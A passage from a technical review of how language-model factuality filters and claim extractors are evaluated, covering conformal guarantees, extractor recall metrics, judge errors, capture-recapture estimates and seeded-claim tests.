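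Counting an empty answer as factual is a reasonable way to treat an abstention, but it can make the reported factuality misleading. If 90 of 100 filtered answers are empty and seven of the other ten are entirely true, the reported factuality is 97%, but only 70% of the non-empty answers are entirely true.

Chen and colleagues propose reporting two further numbers. The non-empty rate is the share of answers with at least one claim left, and non-vacuous factuality is the share of those answers that are entirely true. On any one test set:

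reported factuality = 1 − non-empty rate × (1 − non-vacuous factuality)

In the example, this is 1 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.97. They also measure whether the filtered text still contains enough correct information to answer the question, since a single trivial claim makes an answer non-empty.

When an extractor finds no claims, a calibration based on the claim list records a success, just as it does for a careful abstention. If the answer is rebuilt from the extracted claims, the reader is at least told nothing false, but an annotated answer shows the entire original text without any warnings.

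Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, show how much the convention matters. They studied systems that search for documents up to three times before answering, with each new search drawing on what the last one found. Without filtering, between 55.60% and 76.03% of the answers were fully supported, depending on the model and dataset. With a 95% target, the figure rose to between 95.80% and 97.20%, but most of the answers were empty:

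| Model and dataset | Non-empty answers, 90% target | Non-empty answers, 95% target | Claims kept, 95% target | Non-empty answers fully supported, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 60.6% | 22.0% | 8.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 66.5% | 31.9% | 14.9% | 92.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 63.0% | 51.4% | 28.2% | 93.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, HotpotQA | 51.8% | 10.8% | 5.2% | 78.5% |
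| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | 32.0% | 9.7% | 4.4% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | 78.0% | 48.4% | 31.1% | 95.1% |

For GPT-4o-mini on HotpotQA, the overall figure was 97.20%, but only 78.5% of the non-empty answers were fully supported. A stricter target didn't always make non-empty answers more reliable. When the target rose from 92.5% to 95%, the fully supported share fell from 85.1% to 78.5%.

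One likely reason is that the scorer rewards claims for being on topic, and false claims can be on topic too. It multiplies each document's similarity to the question by its similarity to the claim, then takes the highest result over all the documents.

The sample is also small. Each run used 30 questions for calibration and 30 for testing, so a non-empty rate of 10.8% means about three answers per run. With 30 calibration answers and a 95% target, k is 30, so the most difficult calibration answer alone sets the threshold. The exact percentages could change a lot with more data, but the gap between the overall figure and the non-empty one would remain because it results from the convention.

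Chen and colleagues also found that few true claims survived filtering at high targets, whichever scorer they used. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) reports the same trade-off for agents that choose their own searches.

### Ways to keep more of the answer

Emmenegger and colleagues filter whole answers instead of claims. Their method samples 20 answers to each question, multiplies the claim scores within each answer, and discards any answer whose product falls below a calibrated threshold. It shows one of the remaining answers in full, or abstains. They tested it on 682 biographies and 500 mathematics problems. The method's non-empty answers contained substantially more claims than those from Mohri and Hashimoto's filter, but on biographies a slightly smaller share of those answers were entirely true.

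The comparison of the two methods treated each sentence as a claim instead of using a separate extractor, and the model was asked to write short clauses. This leaves no part of the text out of the list of claims, though a labeller can still overlook a false detail within a sentence.

Reasoning needs a different kind of filter, because removing one step can leave the next without support. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, require each remaining claim to follow from the question, accepted knowledge and the claims before it. A language model draws a graph of which claims depend on which. The filter drops any claim whose supporting claims have been removed, and the method calibrates on these connected groups of claims. On mathematics problems, it reached 90% coherent factuality and kept close to 80% of the claims.

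Rubin-Toles and colleagues assume that a claim splitter exists and don't define where one claim ends and another begins. If the splitter misses a step, the graph omits it, and the claims that relied on it may look independent. The graphs also need material with a logical order. For biographies, they were nonsensical and contained cycles, since a person's birthplace doesn't follow from their profession.

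*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) is only partly right to object that the method assumes access to true logical dependencies, which may not be available. The lower bound of 1 − α requires exchangeable data and correct labels, but not an accurate graph. Only the upper bound depends on the graph's quality. If people label the filtered groups directly instead of inferring the labels from the graph, a poor graph mostly results in lost content.

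Better scores let a filter keep more true claims. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) reports that filtering with hand-designed scores can remove up to 60% of the true claims at strict targets. In the paper, a scorer trained to keep as many true claims as possible under the same guarantee kept up to 141% more of them on mathematics problems.

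### When new answers differ from the calibration answers

The guarantee holds only if new answers resemble the calibration answers. Chen and colleagues tested this with systems that answer from supplied reference texts. They calibrated the filter once with the 50 GPT-4 items per dataset that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled, and once with 50 questions answered by the model under test. With the GPT-4 items, factuality could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was largest on mathematics.

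Some scorers still met the target when the small model Qwen3-4B wrote the answers, but only by removing many more true claims. The same scorers did worse with Llama-3.2-3B, so their robustness didn't carry over. The experiment changed the answering model, the extractor and the labeller together, so its results can't show which change made performance worse.

Chen and colleagues then replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each test answer with plausible false ones. They kept a false claim only if the model accepted it as something it might have written. Factuality dropped sharply as the replaced share grew, and on mathematics it fell quickly even at 10%. Replacing half of the true claims is an extreme test, but a filter calibrated on well-known subjects could face similar conditions when users start asking about obscure ones.

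Adding false claims to the calibration answers restored the guarantee if their share was at least as high as in the test answers. When the share was 25% in both sets, the filter reached its target but left many more answers empty. When it was only 10% in the calibration set, factuality stayed far below the target, so a developer would need to know in advance what share to expect.

Kotte found the same weakness in structured tasks. When he applied thresholds from one dataset to another where the model's error rate was above the target, 14 of 16 transfers broke the guarantee. Continuously adjusting the threshold using feedback on each result didn't fix these cases.

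Chen and colleagues also list changes in the phrasing of the question, the answering model or the extractor as possible sources of such shifts. Even switching to an extractor with higher recall can break the guarantee, because the longer lists of claims will include false ones that the old extractor missed. Some of these may score above the old threshold, which the developer chose using shorter lists, and a rebuilt answer will then repeat errors that it previously left out. The developer has to run the new extractor on the calibration answers, have people label the additional claims, and set the threshold again.

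## Measuring how much of an answer the extractor captured

The limits in the last two sections depend on extractor recall. To measure it, a developer needs the extractor's list and a separate account of what the answer states. Researchers have used four main methods, which can give the same list very different scores.

### Four measurements

Sentence-level detection checks only whether the extractor returned anything. People mark each sentence of the answer as containing a factual claim or not, and then:

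sentence recall = marked sentences with at least one extracted claim / all marked sentences

People give only one yes-or-no label per sentence, which keeps labeling costs down. But an extractor gets full credit for a sentence with five claims even if it lists only one.

Element-level coverage looks inside the sentence. Metropolitansky and Larson have a language model break each sentence into separate pieces of information, called elements, and label each one verifiable or unverifiable. The model then decides which elements the extracted claims cover:

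element recall = verifiable elements covered / all verifiable elements

The "numerous stars and stripes" claim from earlier passes sentence-level detection but leaves the numbers 50 and 13 uncovered.

A third option is to write out the claims that the extractor should have found and look for each one on its list:

reference recall = reference claims with a match on the list / all reference claims

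Measured recall depends on what counts as a match between an extracted claim and a reference claim. Hosseini, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable and Domain-General Abstractive Proposition Segmentation*, require the two to entail each other, so an extracted claim that omits or adds detail fails in one direction. Their entailment model scores each direction from 0 to 1, and the lower score becomes the score for the pair. Recall is the average of the best score that each reference claim gets with any extracted claim.

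Reverse entailment needs no reference list. It turns the usual entailment test around and checks whether the claims, taken together, entail each sentence of the answer:

reverse-entailment recall = sentences that the list entails / all sentences

*FACTEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2024) applies this test to clinical notes. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) applies it to a whole text at once, and its score is the probability that the merged claims entail the text. People can also judge completeness. For *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, three annotators labeled the claims from each of 429 sentences as complete or incomplete, without knowing which extractor had produced the claims.

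### How two scores can disagree

The Harlow Bridge answer has four sentences, and three of them make factual claims. The extractor listed at least one claim from each of those three, so its sentence recall is 3/3, or 100%.

Reverse entailment gives a much lower score, 33%, because the list entails only one of the three sentences, the one about the cost. It doesn't entail the first sentence, because it omits that Finch was an engineer, or the last, because it omits the year 1958. If the opinion about the bridge's beauty also counts as a sentence to cover, the score drops to 25%, although the extractor was right to leave it out.

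The extractor listed six of the eight claims, or 75%. Sentence-level detection overstates this share because it ignores claims missed within a sentence, while reverse entailment understates it because it counts a whole sentence as missed when one detail is lost.

Another flaw in reverse entailment is that an extractor can get a perfect score by copying out the answer without splitting it. When Hosseini and colleagues treated each sentence of some news summaries as a single claim, reverse-entailment recall was 100% and reference recall was 18%. Claims written by people scored only 96.5% on reverse entailment. Huang therefore adds a score for how many distinct claims a list contains, which is zero if the extractor returns the text unchanged.

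The two measures can also rank real extractors differently. On 20 answers from Reddit, Hosseini and colleagues compared Gemini Ultra, prompted with examples, with a much smaller Gemma model that they had trained for the task. Reverse-entailment recall was 73% for Gemini Ultra and almost 100% for Gemma, which suggests that Gemini Ultra missed a lot. Reference recall was 45% for Gemini Ultra and 43% for Gemma, which suggests no real difference.

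The reference scores are low partly because the extractors and the annotators split sentences differently. For example, one Reddit answer said that lots of things that feel good carry some kind of risk. The annotator kept this as one claim, but the model split it into two. Neither of the two entails the original, so the reference claim went unmatched. In a check of 40 passages, the correlation with human judgments was 0.73 for reference recall and 0.65 for reverse-entailment recall. Both measures are therefore informative, but neither can replace a human reading of individual answers.

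### Recall and specificity on Copilot answers

The recall figures in earlier sections come from Metropolitansky and Larson's comparison, which used both sentence-level and element-level scores. The exclusions described earlier left 5,900 of the 6,490 labelled sentences from the 396 Copilot answers, and 63% of the remaining sentences contained a factual claim. The comparison also included AFaCTA and Factcheck-GPT, which in this test only classified sentences as containing a claim or not.

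Recall needs to be read alongside specificity. The extractor should leave out sentences or elements with nothing to check, and specificity is the share of these that it does leave out. An extractor that returned something for every sentence would have a sentence recall of 100% and a specificity of 0%.

| Method | Sentence recall | Sentence specificity | Element recall | Element specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
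| Claimify | 93.9% | 88.3% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| DnD | 99.6% | 2.7% | 92.2% | 19.5% |
| SAFE | 99.5% | 6.5% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| VERISCORE | 67.8% | 97.9% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| AFaCTA | 94.5% | 59.8% | – | – |
| Factcheck-GPT | 96.1% | 56.5% | – | – |

DnD and SAFE have nearly perfect sentence recall because they extract something from almost every sentence. DnD correctly classified 63.7% of sentences by whether they contained a claim, and SAFE 65.0%, but assuming that every sentence contained one would have been right for 63%. Claimify classified 91.8% correctly.

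Element recall is more informative about what the extractors captured. DnD scored highest, but it also included about 80% of the unverifiable elements. SAFE listed almost twice as many claims as Claimify but captured practically the same share of verifiable elements, so a longer list isn't necessarily more complete.

Comparing the two recall scores shows roughly where each extractor loses claims. Claimify skipped 6.1% of the sentences that contained claims and missed 12.4% of the verifiable elements. If skipped sentences contain as many elements as other sentences, about half of Claimify's losses came from skipped sentences and the rest from sentences it extracted only in part. On the same assumption, skipped sentences account for almost none of SAFE's losses and about three quarters of VERISCORE's. These shares are approximate because the two scores cover different sets of sentences.

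VERISCORE's recall is low partly because its definition of a claim differs from the annotators'. It extracts specific events and states, whereas the annotators marked anything that evidence could settle. Some of the sentences counted as misses are therefore ones it was designed to skip.

The element scores cover only 81% of the 5,900 sentences, because Metropolitansky and Larson kept a sentence only if GPT-4o's element labels agreed with the human label on whether it contained anything verifiable. This makes the two levels consistent, but it removes about 1,100 sentences, probably including many borderline ones, where extractors are most likely to make mistakes. The element recall figures may therefore somewhat overstate recall for answers as a whole. However, every method ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and a current model using the same prompts would probably miss less.

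### Omissions in clinical notes

FactEHR, Munnangi and colleagues' dataset, shows how much recall can depend on the model. They gave 2,168 notes from three hospital systems to GPT-4o, o1-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B, using the same prompt. The notes are harder to split into claims than chatbot answers because they contain medical shorthand and have often lost their headings and tables.

The models extracted very different numbers of facts. From discharge summaries, o1-mini extracted 1.55 facts per sentence and Llama 3 8B extracted 0.60. Llama 3 8B found facts in only about 20% of the sentences in discharge summaries and progress notes, and on long notes it sometimes got stuck in an endless loop.

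GPT-4o then judged entailment in both directions. Precision is the share of extracted facts that the note entails, and recall is reverse-entailment recall:

| Model | Precision, procedure notes | Recall, procedure notes | Weighted recall, procedure notes | Precision, nursing notes | Recall, nursing notes | Weighted recall, nursing notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 78.7% | 92.4% | 97.5% | 88.9% | 92.2% |
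| o1-mini | 97.8% | 78.4% | 93.0% | 96.6% | 88.5% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 95.9% | 64.2% | 85.7% | 93.2% | 77.3% | 83.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 84.2% | 49.4% | 73.7% | 84.1% | 56.6% | 69.9% |

Recall varied much more than precision. On procedure notes, precision spanned 14 percentage points and recall spanned 29. A developer who checked only the extracted facts would see little difference between GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, although their recall differed by more than 14 points.

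The weighted scores count a sentence with several facts more heavily than a sentence with one:

weighted recall = total weight of the entailed sentences / total weight of all sentences

Fragments such as a stray number or unit get a weight of zero, which is reasonable because they contain nothing to extract. For the other sentences, Munnangi and colleagues estimate the number of facts by assigning each extracted fact to the sentence it most resembles. The weights therefore seem to come from the same list that is being scored. If so, a sentence that the extractor skipped would usually get no facts and would hardly affect the score. Llama 3 8B gained the most from weighting on both types of note, as we would expect if the weights have this flaw. The unweighted scores penalize the extractor for fragments, but they also count the sentences it skipped.

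Medical experts also read 20 of the lists and judged only one to be complete. Some lists from long notes contained more than 200 facts and still omitted content. The share of complete lists can be much lower than the recall scores because a single missing fact makes a list incomplete. If an extractor finds each of a note's 50 facts independently with a probability of 95%, it will produce a complete list only about 8% of the time.

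### Reference lists are incomplete too

Reference recall would directly measure extractor recall if the reference list contained every claim in the text. If a claim is missing from the list, an extractor can miss it without losing any points. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) report in *PaperTrail* that no benchmark with such a complete list exists for scientific texts. Munnangi and colleagues had the same problem with clinical notes and used reverse entailment as a substitute.

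PaperTrail, a tool for checking answers about research papers, extracts claims with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested this extraction step against two imperfect reference sets. Its recall was 0.88 on 50 biomedical abstracts in which people had marked the sentences containing claims, and 0.62 on 50 paragraphs for which an older model, Llama 2 13B, had written the reference claims. The researchers attribute the lower score to errors in the model-written references.

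On the biomedical abstracts, 37% of the extracted claims matched nothing in the reference set. On inspection, most of these were valid claims that the reference set lacked. The recall of 0.88 therefore covers only the claims that annotators had marked. If they marked mostly prominent claims, recall over all claims could be lower.

Some researchers have a stronger model write the reference list. For *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark about claims in peer reviews, o4-mini wrote the reference claims and GPT-5-mini decided whether an extracted claim expressed the same proposition as a reference claim. People checked that each reference claim was atomic and made sense without context, but this check doesn't reveal claims that o4-mini left out.

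References made for another purpose can also be a poor fit. *CREDENCE* (2026) uses sentences that Wikipedia editors had split in two, and notes that the editors often paraphrase or leave out the subject. An extractor that stays close to the original wording may then fail to match these references. For news text, the paper uses rule-based splits, and uses the results only to compare models, not to measure absolute quality.

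*VeriFact*, the 2025 method that tries to repair SAFE's lists, used references written by people. Four annotators reviewed 1,168 extracted facts, completed those that lacked context, and added missing ones. Two annotators worked on each answer separately, and the scores are averages over their two lists. In the table, GPT-4o judged all three measures:

| Extractor | Human-written facts covered | Extracted facts that are incomplete | Missing facts per answer |
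|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 60.0% | 70.4% | 0.86 |
| SAFE | 77.5% | 56.7% | 1.22 |
| Factcheck-GPT | 72.5% | 41.7% | 1.46 |
| VERIFY | 78.7% | 43.4% | 0.51 |
| VeriFact | 87.1% | 22.5% | 0.76 |

The missing facts are only relations such as time and cause, as in the earlier review of SAFE's output. The search for them starts from words in the answer that appear in none of the extracted facts. VERIFY, another pipeline from 2025, has the lowest count of missing facts, partly because it extracts fewer and longer facts, which leave out fewer of the answer's words. VeriFact's extractor has a higher count than VERIFY but covers more of the human-written facts.

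The test probably favours VeriFact. The annotators seem to have started from SAFE's lists and corrected the same two problems VeriFact was designed to fix. The researchers also chose answers in which those problems were common, so SAFE would probably do better on typical answers. VeriFact may have gained another advantage from using GPT-4o as one of its three models for finding problems, but this explains little of its lead, since a version without GPT-4o still covered 86.4% of the human-written facts.

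Incomplete facts can hide errors as well as create them. When people completed the incomplete facts in this dataset, the verifier's verdict changed for 24.9% of them. The verifier marked far fewer facts as supported and more as contradicted.

### Deciding what counts as a match

Even with a fixed reference list, recall can double if near matches count. Chausson and Ross (2026), in *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale*, had Claude Sonnet 5 extract claims from batches of 30 tweets about the 2020 US election and the 2022 football World Cup. One of the researchers listed the claims in 24 batches by hand and compared the two lists:

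| Tweets | Exact matches only | Partial matches included |
|---|---|---|
| US election | 29% | 56% |
| World Cup | 23% | 63% |

Counting partial matches also changes which set of tweets appears harder. Election tweets have the higher recall if only exact matches count, but World Cup tweets do if partial matches count too. In one partial match, the model's claim was "The media is biased against Qatar" and the human's was that the media was biased against the Qatar World Cup. That is close enough for a catalogue of political opinions, but fact-checking the two claims could require different evidence.

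The task was to find the main opinions in a mixed batch of tweets, and the instructions told the model to leave out the events offered as evidence for them, so the low scores don't mean that Claude Sonnet 5 would miss half the claims in a chatbot answer. The scores also depended on how the researchers grouped the tweets. When they mixed topics and political communities within a batch, recall with partial matches fell to 48% for the election and 51% for the World Cup.

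Many automatic measures need a numerical threshold for a match. Martin-Boyle and colleagues convert each claim into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and count two claims as a match if their cosine similarity is above 0.9. They chose a high threshold so that claims on the same topic wouldn't match unless they meant nearly the same thing. A lower threshold would raise the measured recall without any change to the extractor. Similarity scores can also be high for two sentences that differ only in a number, so "The Harlow Bridge reopened in 1958" might match the same sentence with the year 1961. Two-way entailment is safer here because neither sentence entails the other.

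Two-way entailment gives no credit for a claim that lacks one detail. Suppose a reference list for the bridge combines the last two claims into "Ferry traffic stopped after the bridge reopened in 1958". The extractor's version lacks the year and doesn't match, so its recall is five out of seven, or 71%. If a looser rule accepts the match, recall rises to six out of seven, or 86%, but the results no longer reflect the missing year. A developer should therefore report partial matches separately and record which detail each one lacks.

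### Hand checks of recent extractors

People can avoid some of these problems by comparing the list with the answer directly. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers checked the claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 answers, which were biographies and texts about chemistry, physics, biology and geography. The model had listed 410 claims, and the researchers found three that it had missed, which gives a recall of about 99.3%.

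This is far above Claimify's 87.6%, but the two figures come from different tests. Biographies and descriptions of places consist mostly of plain statements, while the Copilot answers include advice, comparisons and long lists. Someone reading through an answer may also overlook a small detail that they would notice when comparing element by element. Even if the researchers found every miss and misses are independent, three misses are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 1.9%. If misses cluster within answers, the rate could be higher.

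The check still suggests that a recent model can capture nearly everything in simple factual prose. It is much weaker evidence for causal explanations or hedged claims. A developer whose users ask for advice or comparisons needs a separate sample of answers to those requests.

### Mistakes by the judge

Most of these scores use a language model as the judge, which may overlook the same things as the extractor. In Metropolitansky and Larson's comparison, GPT-4o extracted the claims, broke the sentences into elements and judged the coverage. Metropolitansky and Larson checked the elements for 80 sentences by hand and found that 76 sets met all their criteria. In two of the other four, the elements left out part of the sentence. One of these two sentences said that Google's policy of encouraging employees to spend 20% of their time on projects had led to Gmail, Google News and Google Maps, but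 the elements left out this connection, so an extractor that also missed it would not get a lower score.

A judge can also fill gaps from its own knowledge. GPT-4o marked as covered the statement that these three are among Google's most popular products, although none of the extracted claims included it. GPT-4o wrongly counted elements as covered in about 3% of the labels that people reviewed. This probably shifts recall by a few percentage points at most, too little to change the gap between Claimify and VERISCORE but enough to matter for a guarantee.

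The clinical results may need a larger correction. Experts labelled 1,036 of Munnangi and colleagues' entailment pairs. GPT-4o accepted 96% of the pairs that the experts considered entailed, but the experts agreed with only 86% of the pairs it accepted. If both rates apply to the recall test, a measured recall of 79% corresponds to a true recall of about 79% × 0.86/0.96, or 71%.

Using several models doesn't necessarily reveal a fact that they all omit. In one published FactEHR example, all four models left out that the radiologist had compared the image with an earlier one and that the report was final.

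Judges can also be too strict. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) measures how many expert observations a model's chess commentary mentions. This is answer completeness rather than extractor recall, but the matching step is similar. In its calibration study, the model judge was stricter than human annotators (0.33 against 0.41–0.47), so the reported scores are lower bounds. A judge in one study may not err in the same direction as a judge in another.

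A developer can test a judge by deleting claims from a complete list and checking whether it detects the omissions. Huang built test cases this way from Wikipedia summaries and combined them with tests for unsupported and overlapping claims. Four existing entailment models classified between 89.5% and 94.3% of the full set correctly. The weakest accepted about a fifth of the cases it should have rejected. A model trained on similar examples reached 99.1%, although it may do less well on real lists, where omissions aren't chosen in advance.

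## Estimating the claims that no extractor found

All the measurements in the previous section compare the extractor's list with another account of the answer, which can also lack claims. Capture-recapture can estimate how many claims are missing from both. Biologists use it to count animals. If they mark 50 fish, release them, and later find marks on half of a second catch, they have probably marked about half the fish in the lake, so the lake holds roughly 100 fish.

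### Two lists and their overlap

With claims, two extractors take the place of the two catches. Suppose extractor A lists 40 claims from a set of answers, extractor B lists 36, and 32 claims are on both lists. A found 32 of B's 36 claims, or 89%. If B's claims are a fair sample of all the claims, A probably found about 89% of those too:

estimated total = (A's claims × B's claims) / shared claims = 40 × 36 / 32 = 45

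A's estimated recall is 40/45, or 0.89. The two lists contain 44 different claims between them, so about one claim escaped both.

This simple formula has a flaw. If A's list contains everything on B's, it implies that nothing is missing, although both may have missed the same claim. Webster and Kemp (2013), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, derive a better estimate for searches that try to find everything:

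missed by both = (only on A's list + 1) × (only on B's list + 1) / shared claims

Here that gives 9 × 5 / 32, or 1.4 missed claims, with a standard deviation of about 1.5.

If the answers also contain ten claims that neither extractor can find, perhaps because both prompts exclude hedged statements, the lists and their overlap don't change, so the estimated total is still 45. The true total is 55, and A's true recall is 40/55, or about 0.73. The standard deviation doesn't reflect this error, since 55 is more than six standard deviations above the estimate. Using more answers would make the estimate look more precise without correcting it.

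The same thing can happen with the Harlow Bridge answer. The extractor missed Finch's profession and the 1958 reopening. If a second extractor misses only the reopening, it lists seven claims and shares six with the first. The estimated total is then 6 × 7 / 6 = 7, which leaves out the reopening.

Shared blind spots therefore make recall look too high. Claims that are merely harder to find have the same effect. If each extractor finds 90 of 100 plain claims and 50 of 100 hedged ones, each lists 140 claims and their lists share about 106, which gives an estimated total of 185 instead of 200. A developer can correct this by estimating each group separately, which gives 100 for both. The correction works only if the lists include some hedged claims.

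Mistakes in matching the two lists push the estimate the other way. If the developer fails to recognise four of the 32 shared claims because the extractors worded them differently, the estimated total rises to 51 and A's recall falls to 0.78. Claims that B invented also count as misses for A, so the developer should first remove every claim that the answer doesn't entail.

Gadrich and Katriel's method avoids matching. It uses only the number of defects each inspector found in each item, and estimates recall from how closely the two inspectors' counts rise and fall together. It assumes that the number of defects per item follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. The number of claims per model answer probably violates this assumption badly. Both extractors list more claims from long answers than from short ones, so their counts would rise and fall together and the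 method would overestimate recall.

### How the method has fared elsewhere

Literature searches are a favourable case for capture-recapture. Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, looked for clinical trials in ten years of one diabetes journal, once through the Medline database and once by hand. They estimated that there were 160 articles, two of which neither search had found (95% confidence interval zero to six). People overlooked articles when searching by hand, while Medline missed articles with poor indexing or vague abstracts, so independence is fairly plausible. Spoor and colleagues warn, however, that the estimate will be too low if articles found by one search are more likely to be found by the other.

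Webster and Kemp describe a review in which one author found 177 relevant papers, the other found 265, and 171 were on both lists. They estimate that there were about four more that neither author found. They caution that if some papers are much harder to find than others, both searchers may miss most of them and overestimate their own accuracy.

Software inspection provides a tougher test, because researchers can use documents whose defects they already know. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used inspections by NASA professionals of requirements documents that each had between 15 and 29 known defects. The estimates tended to be too low, and no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

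Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife estimator, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. In its simplest form, for k lists, it is:

estimated total = different items found + items on only one list × (k − 1)/k

For extractors A and B, 12 claims are on only one list, so the estimate is 44 + 12 × 1/2 = 50. This is closer to the true 55 than the earlier estimate, but still too low. Running one extractor four times would not provide the four inspectors needed according to Briand and colleagues' results, because every run would use the same prompt and miss many of the same claims.

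Researchers have also applied the idea to knowledge bases such as Wikidata, a public database of facts that volunteers edit. One method treats each edit as a random draw from the real world and estimates the number of entities from how often the same ones recur. According to *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023), these estimates approached the true number of entities for five of the eight classes tested. Razniewski and colleagues stress that the samples must come from the world, not from the database. For claims, this means the second extractor must work from the answer without seeing the first one's list.

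Matching is a problem in this field too. In *Inferring the size of the causal universe*, Berenberg and Bagrow (2018) compared three collections of cause-and-effect statements to estimate how many causes and effects people recognise. They first merged descriptions with a similarity score above 0.95, treating them as the same cause or effect. They estimated that the collections covered about 6% of some 293,000 causes and effects. A stricter threshold would have reduced the overlap and raised the estimated total.

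No published work seems to have used capture-recapture on claims extracted from model-written prose. The closest work is probably *Context Engineering* (2026), a guide for people who write documents with AI tools. It cites the method to support having several tools review a document, and suggests that two or three passes find nearly all defects. But later passes would also find few new defects if the tools all missed the same ones.

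Developers could easily test this method on claims before relying on it, by having people list every claim in a few dozen answers and comparing that count with the estimate from two extractors. The extractors should differ as much as possible in model, prompt and definition of a claim. Until someone runs such a test, it is safest to treat the estimated number of missed claims as a minimum.

### Planting claims in an answer

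Seeding can measure recall on claims that extractors tend to miss. The developer inserts known claims, or seeds, into ordinary answers, runs the extractor, and counts how many seeds it lists. If it finds 92 of 100 true seeds and 85 of 100 false ones, false-claim recall on the seeds is 85%. The developer doesn't need a complete list of the other claims in the answers.

Briand and colleagues trace this idea to a 1972 proposal by Mills to plant artificial defects in a program before testing it. They also report the main criticism, that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones.

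Planted claims could have the same weakness. Someone asked to add a fact to an answer will probably write a short sentence with a name or number in it, which is just what extractors handle best. The sentence may also stand out from the text around it. A more useful set of seeds would vary their form, as in these additions to the Harlow Bridge answer:

| What varies | Simple seed | Seed that tests a likely weakness |
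|---|---|---|
| Grammar | "The bridge charged a toll until 1949." | "After the toll ended in 1949, traffic doubled." |
| Certainty | "The bridge is 240 metres long." | "The bridge is probably about 240 metres long." |
| Position | A sentence near the start | The eleventh item in a long list |
| Plausibility, for false seeds | An opening date of 1731 | An opening date of 1913 |

The best false seeds are probably small changes to true claims already in the answer. Changing 1931 to 1913 leaves the position and grammar the same, so if the extractor lists the true date more often than the false one, the likely reason is that the false date is false. The test should include famous subjects as well as obscure ones, because an extractor can silently correct only errors about facts it has learned. It should also include mistakes models have actually made, since invented ones may be too obvious.

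The measured recall depends on the mix of seeds. Suppose an extractor finds 98% of the plainly stated seeds and 60% of the presupposed ones. With equal numbers of each, its measured recall is 79%. If only a fifth of the claims in real answers are presupposed, a better estimate is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 60%, or about 90%. The developer therefore needs a hand-labelled sample of ordinary answers to find out how common each type is.

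*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, an August 2026 study of medical notes, includes a test that comes close to seeding. The researchers wrote 30 fictional consultations and lists of the facts that a good note should contain. A model then extracted facts from the transcripts without seeing those lists. It recovered 646 of 650 facts, or 99.4%, in the 27 consultations whose extracted lists passed a quality check. The count excludes the other three consultations.

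With the first version of the extraction prompt, 19 of the 57 lists from recordings of real consultations failed the quality check, compared with 3 of the 30 from written ones. The check covered other errors besides omissions, but the gap suggests that an extractor's results on text written for a test may not hold for ordinary text. The human lists also left out 13 important facts that the model found.

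### Why a judge can overlook a missing fact

The main experiment in the same study tests whether judges notice omissions. A judge is a model that reads a consultation transcript and the resulting note and reports any problems. The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each made up of a clean note and a copy with one change. They removed a fact from 298 of the copies and added or altered something in the other 202. They graded each removed fact by its medical importance and by how much of it remained elsewhere in the note.

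Facts were hard to remove because the notes repeat them. Only 71 of 126 attempts to delete every trace of a fact passed a later check.

Eight versions of a judge then scored the notes. The evaluation left out five pairs from consultations that the researchers had used to develop prompts. When the twin contained an addition or alteration, the judges scored it lower than the clean note in 79–94% of cases, counting ties as half. When the twin was missing a fact, they did so in only 50–63% of cases. Guessing would give 50%.

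In real use, the judge has no complete copy of the same note to compare with. When notes were judged singly, the version with the best paired score flagged 8.3% of the notes with a missing fact and 6.5% of the complete notes. Two versions flagged over 40% of the incomplete notes, but also about 32% of the complete ones. Rewording the prompt and asking the judge eight times didn't produce a usable detector either.

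The researchers' explanation is that an omission gives the judge nothing to point at. They therefore had a model list the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and then had the judge decide for each fact whether the note contained it. They compared three approaches on 131 pairs with a missing fact:

| Approach | Incomplete note scored lower |
|---|---|
| One overall score | 57.0% |
| One overall score, with a list of facts in the prompt | 63.4% |
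| A separate verdict on each fact | 78.6% |

The list alone accounts for about a third of the gain, and the separate verdicts account for the rest. This split is approximate because the middle figure comes from a single run.

Averaging the separate verdicts into one score obscures omissions, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. Flagging a note whenever a critical fact was absent worked better. On the full set, this rule caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt that told the model to list the facts and then check each one caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms, when the model was allowed to reason. Both methods are clear improvements, but they still missed most of the incomplete notes.

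The study has important limits. The researchers work for a company that sells evaluation tools, and one of them was the physician who checked the results. The thresholds also didn't carry over to real notes from commercial products, where the rule about critical facts flagged 22.4% of notes in which earlier reviewers had found no problem.

### From missing facts to missing claims

Checking whether a claim list covers an answer is a similar task, with the answer in place of the transcript and the list in place of the note. Asking a model "Is anything missing?" again gives it nothing specific to look for, so it is probably better to break the answer into pieces and ask whether the list covers each one. Metropolitansky and Larson's element-level coverage already works this way.

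The study also cites some evidence from outside medicine. AbsenceBench, a 2025 test, gave models an original document and an edited copy. The models were good at finding insertions but much worse at finding deletions.

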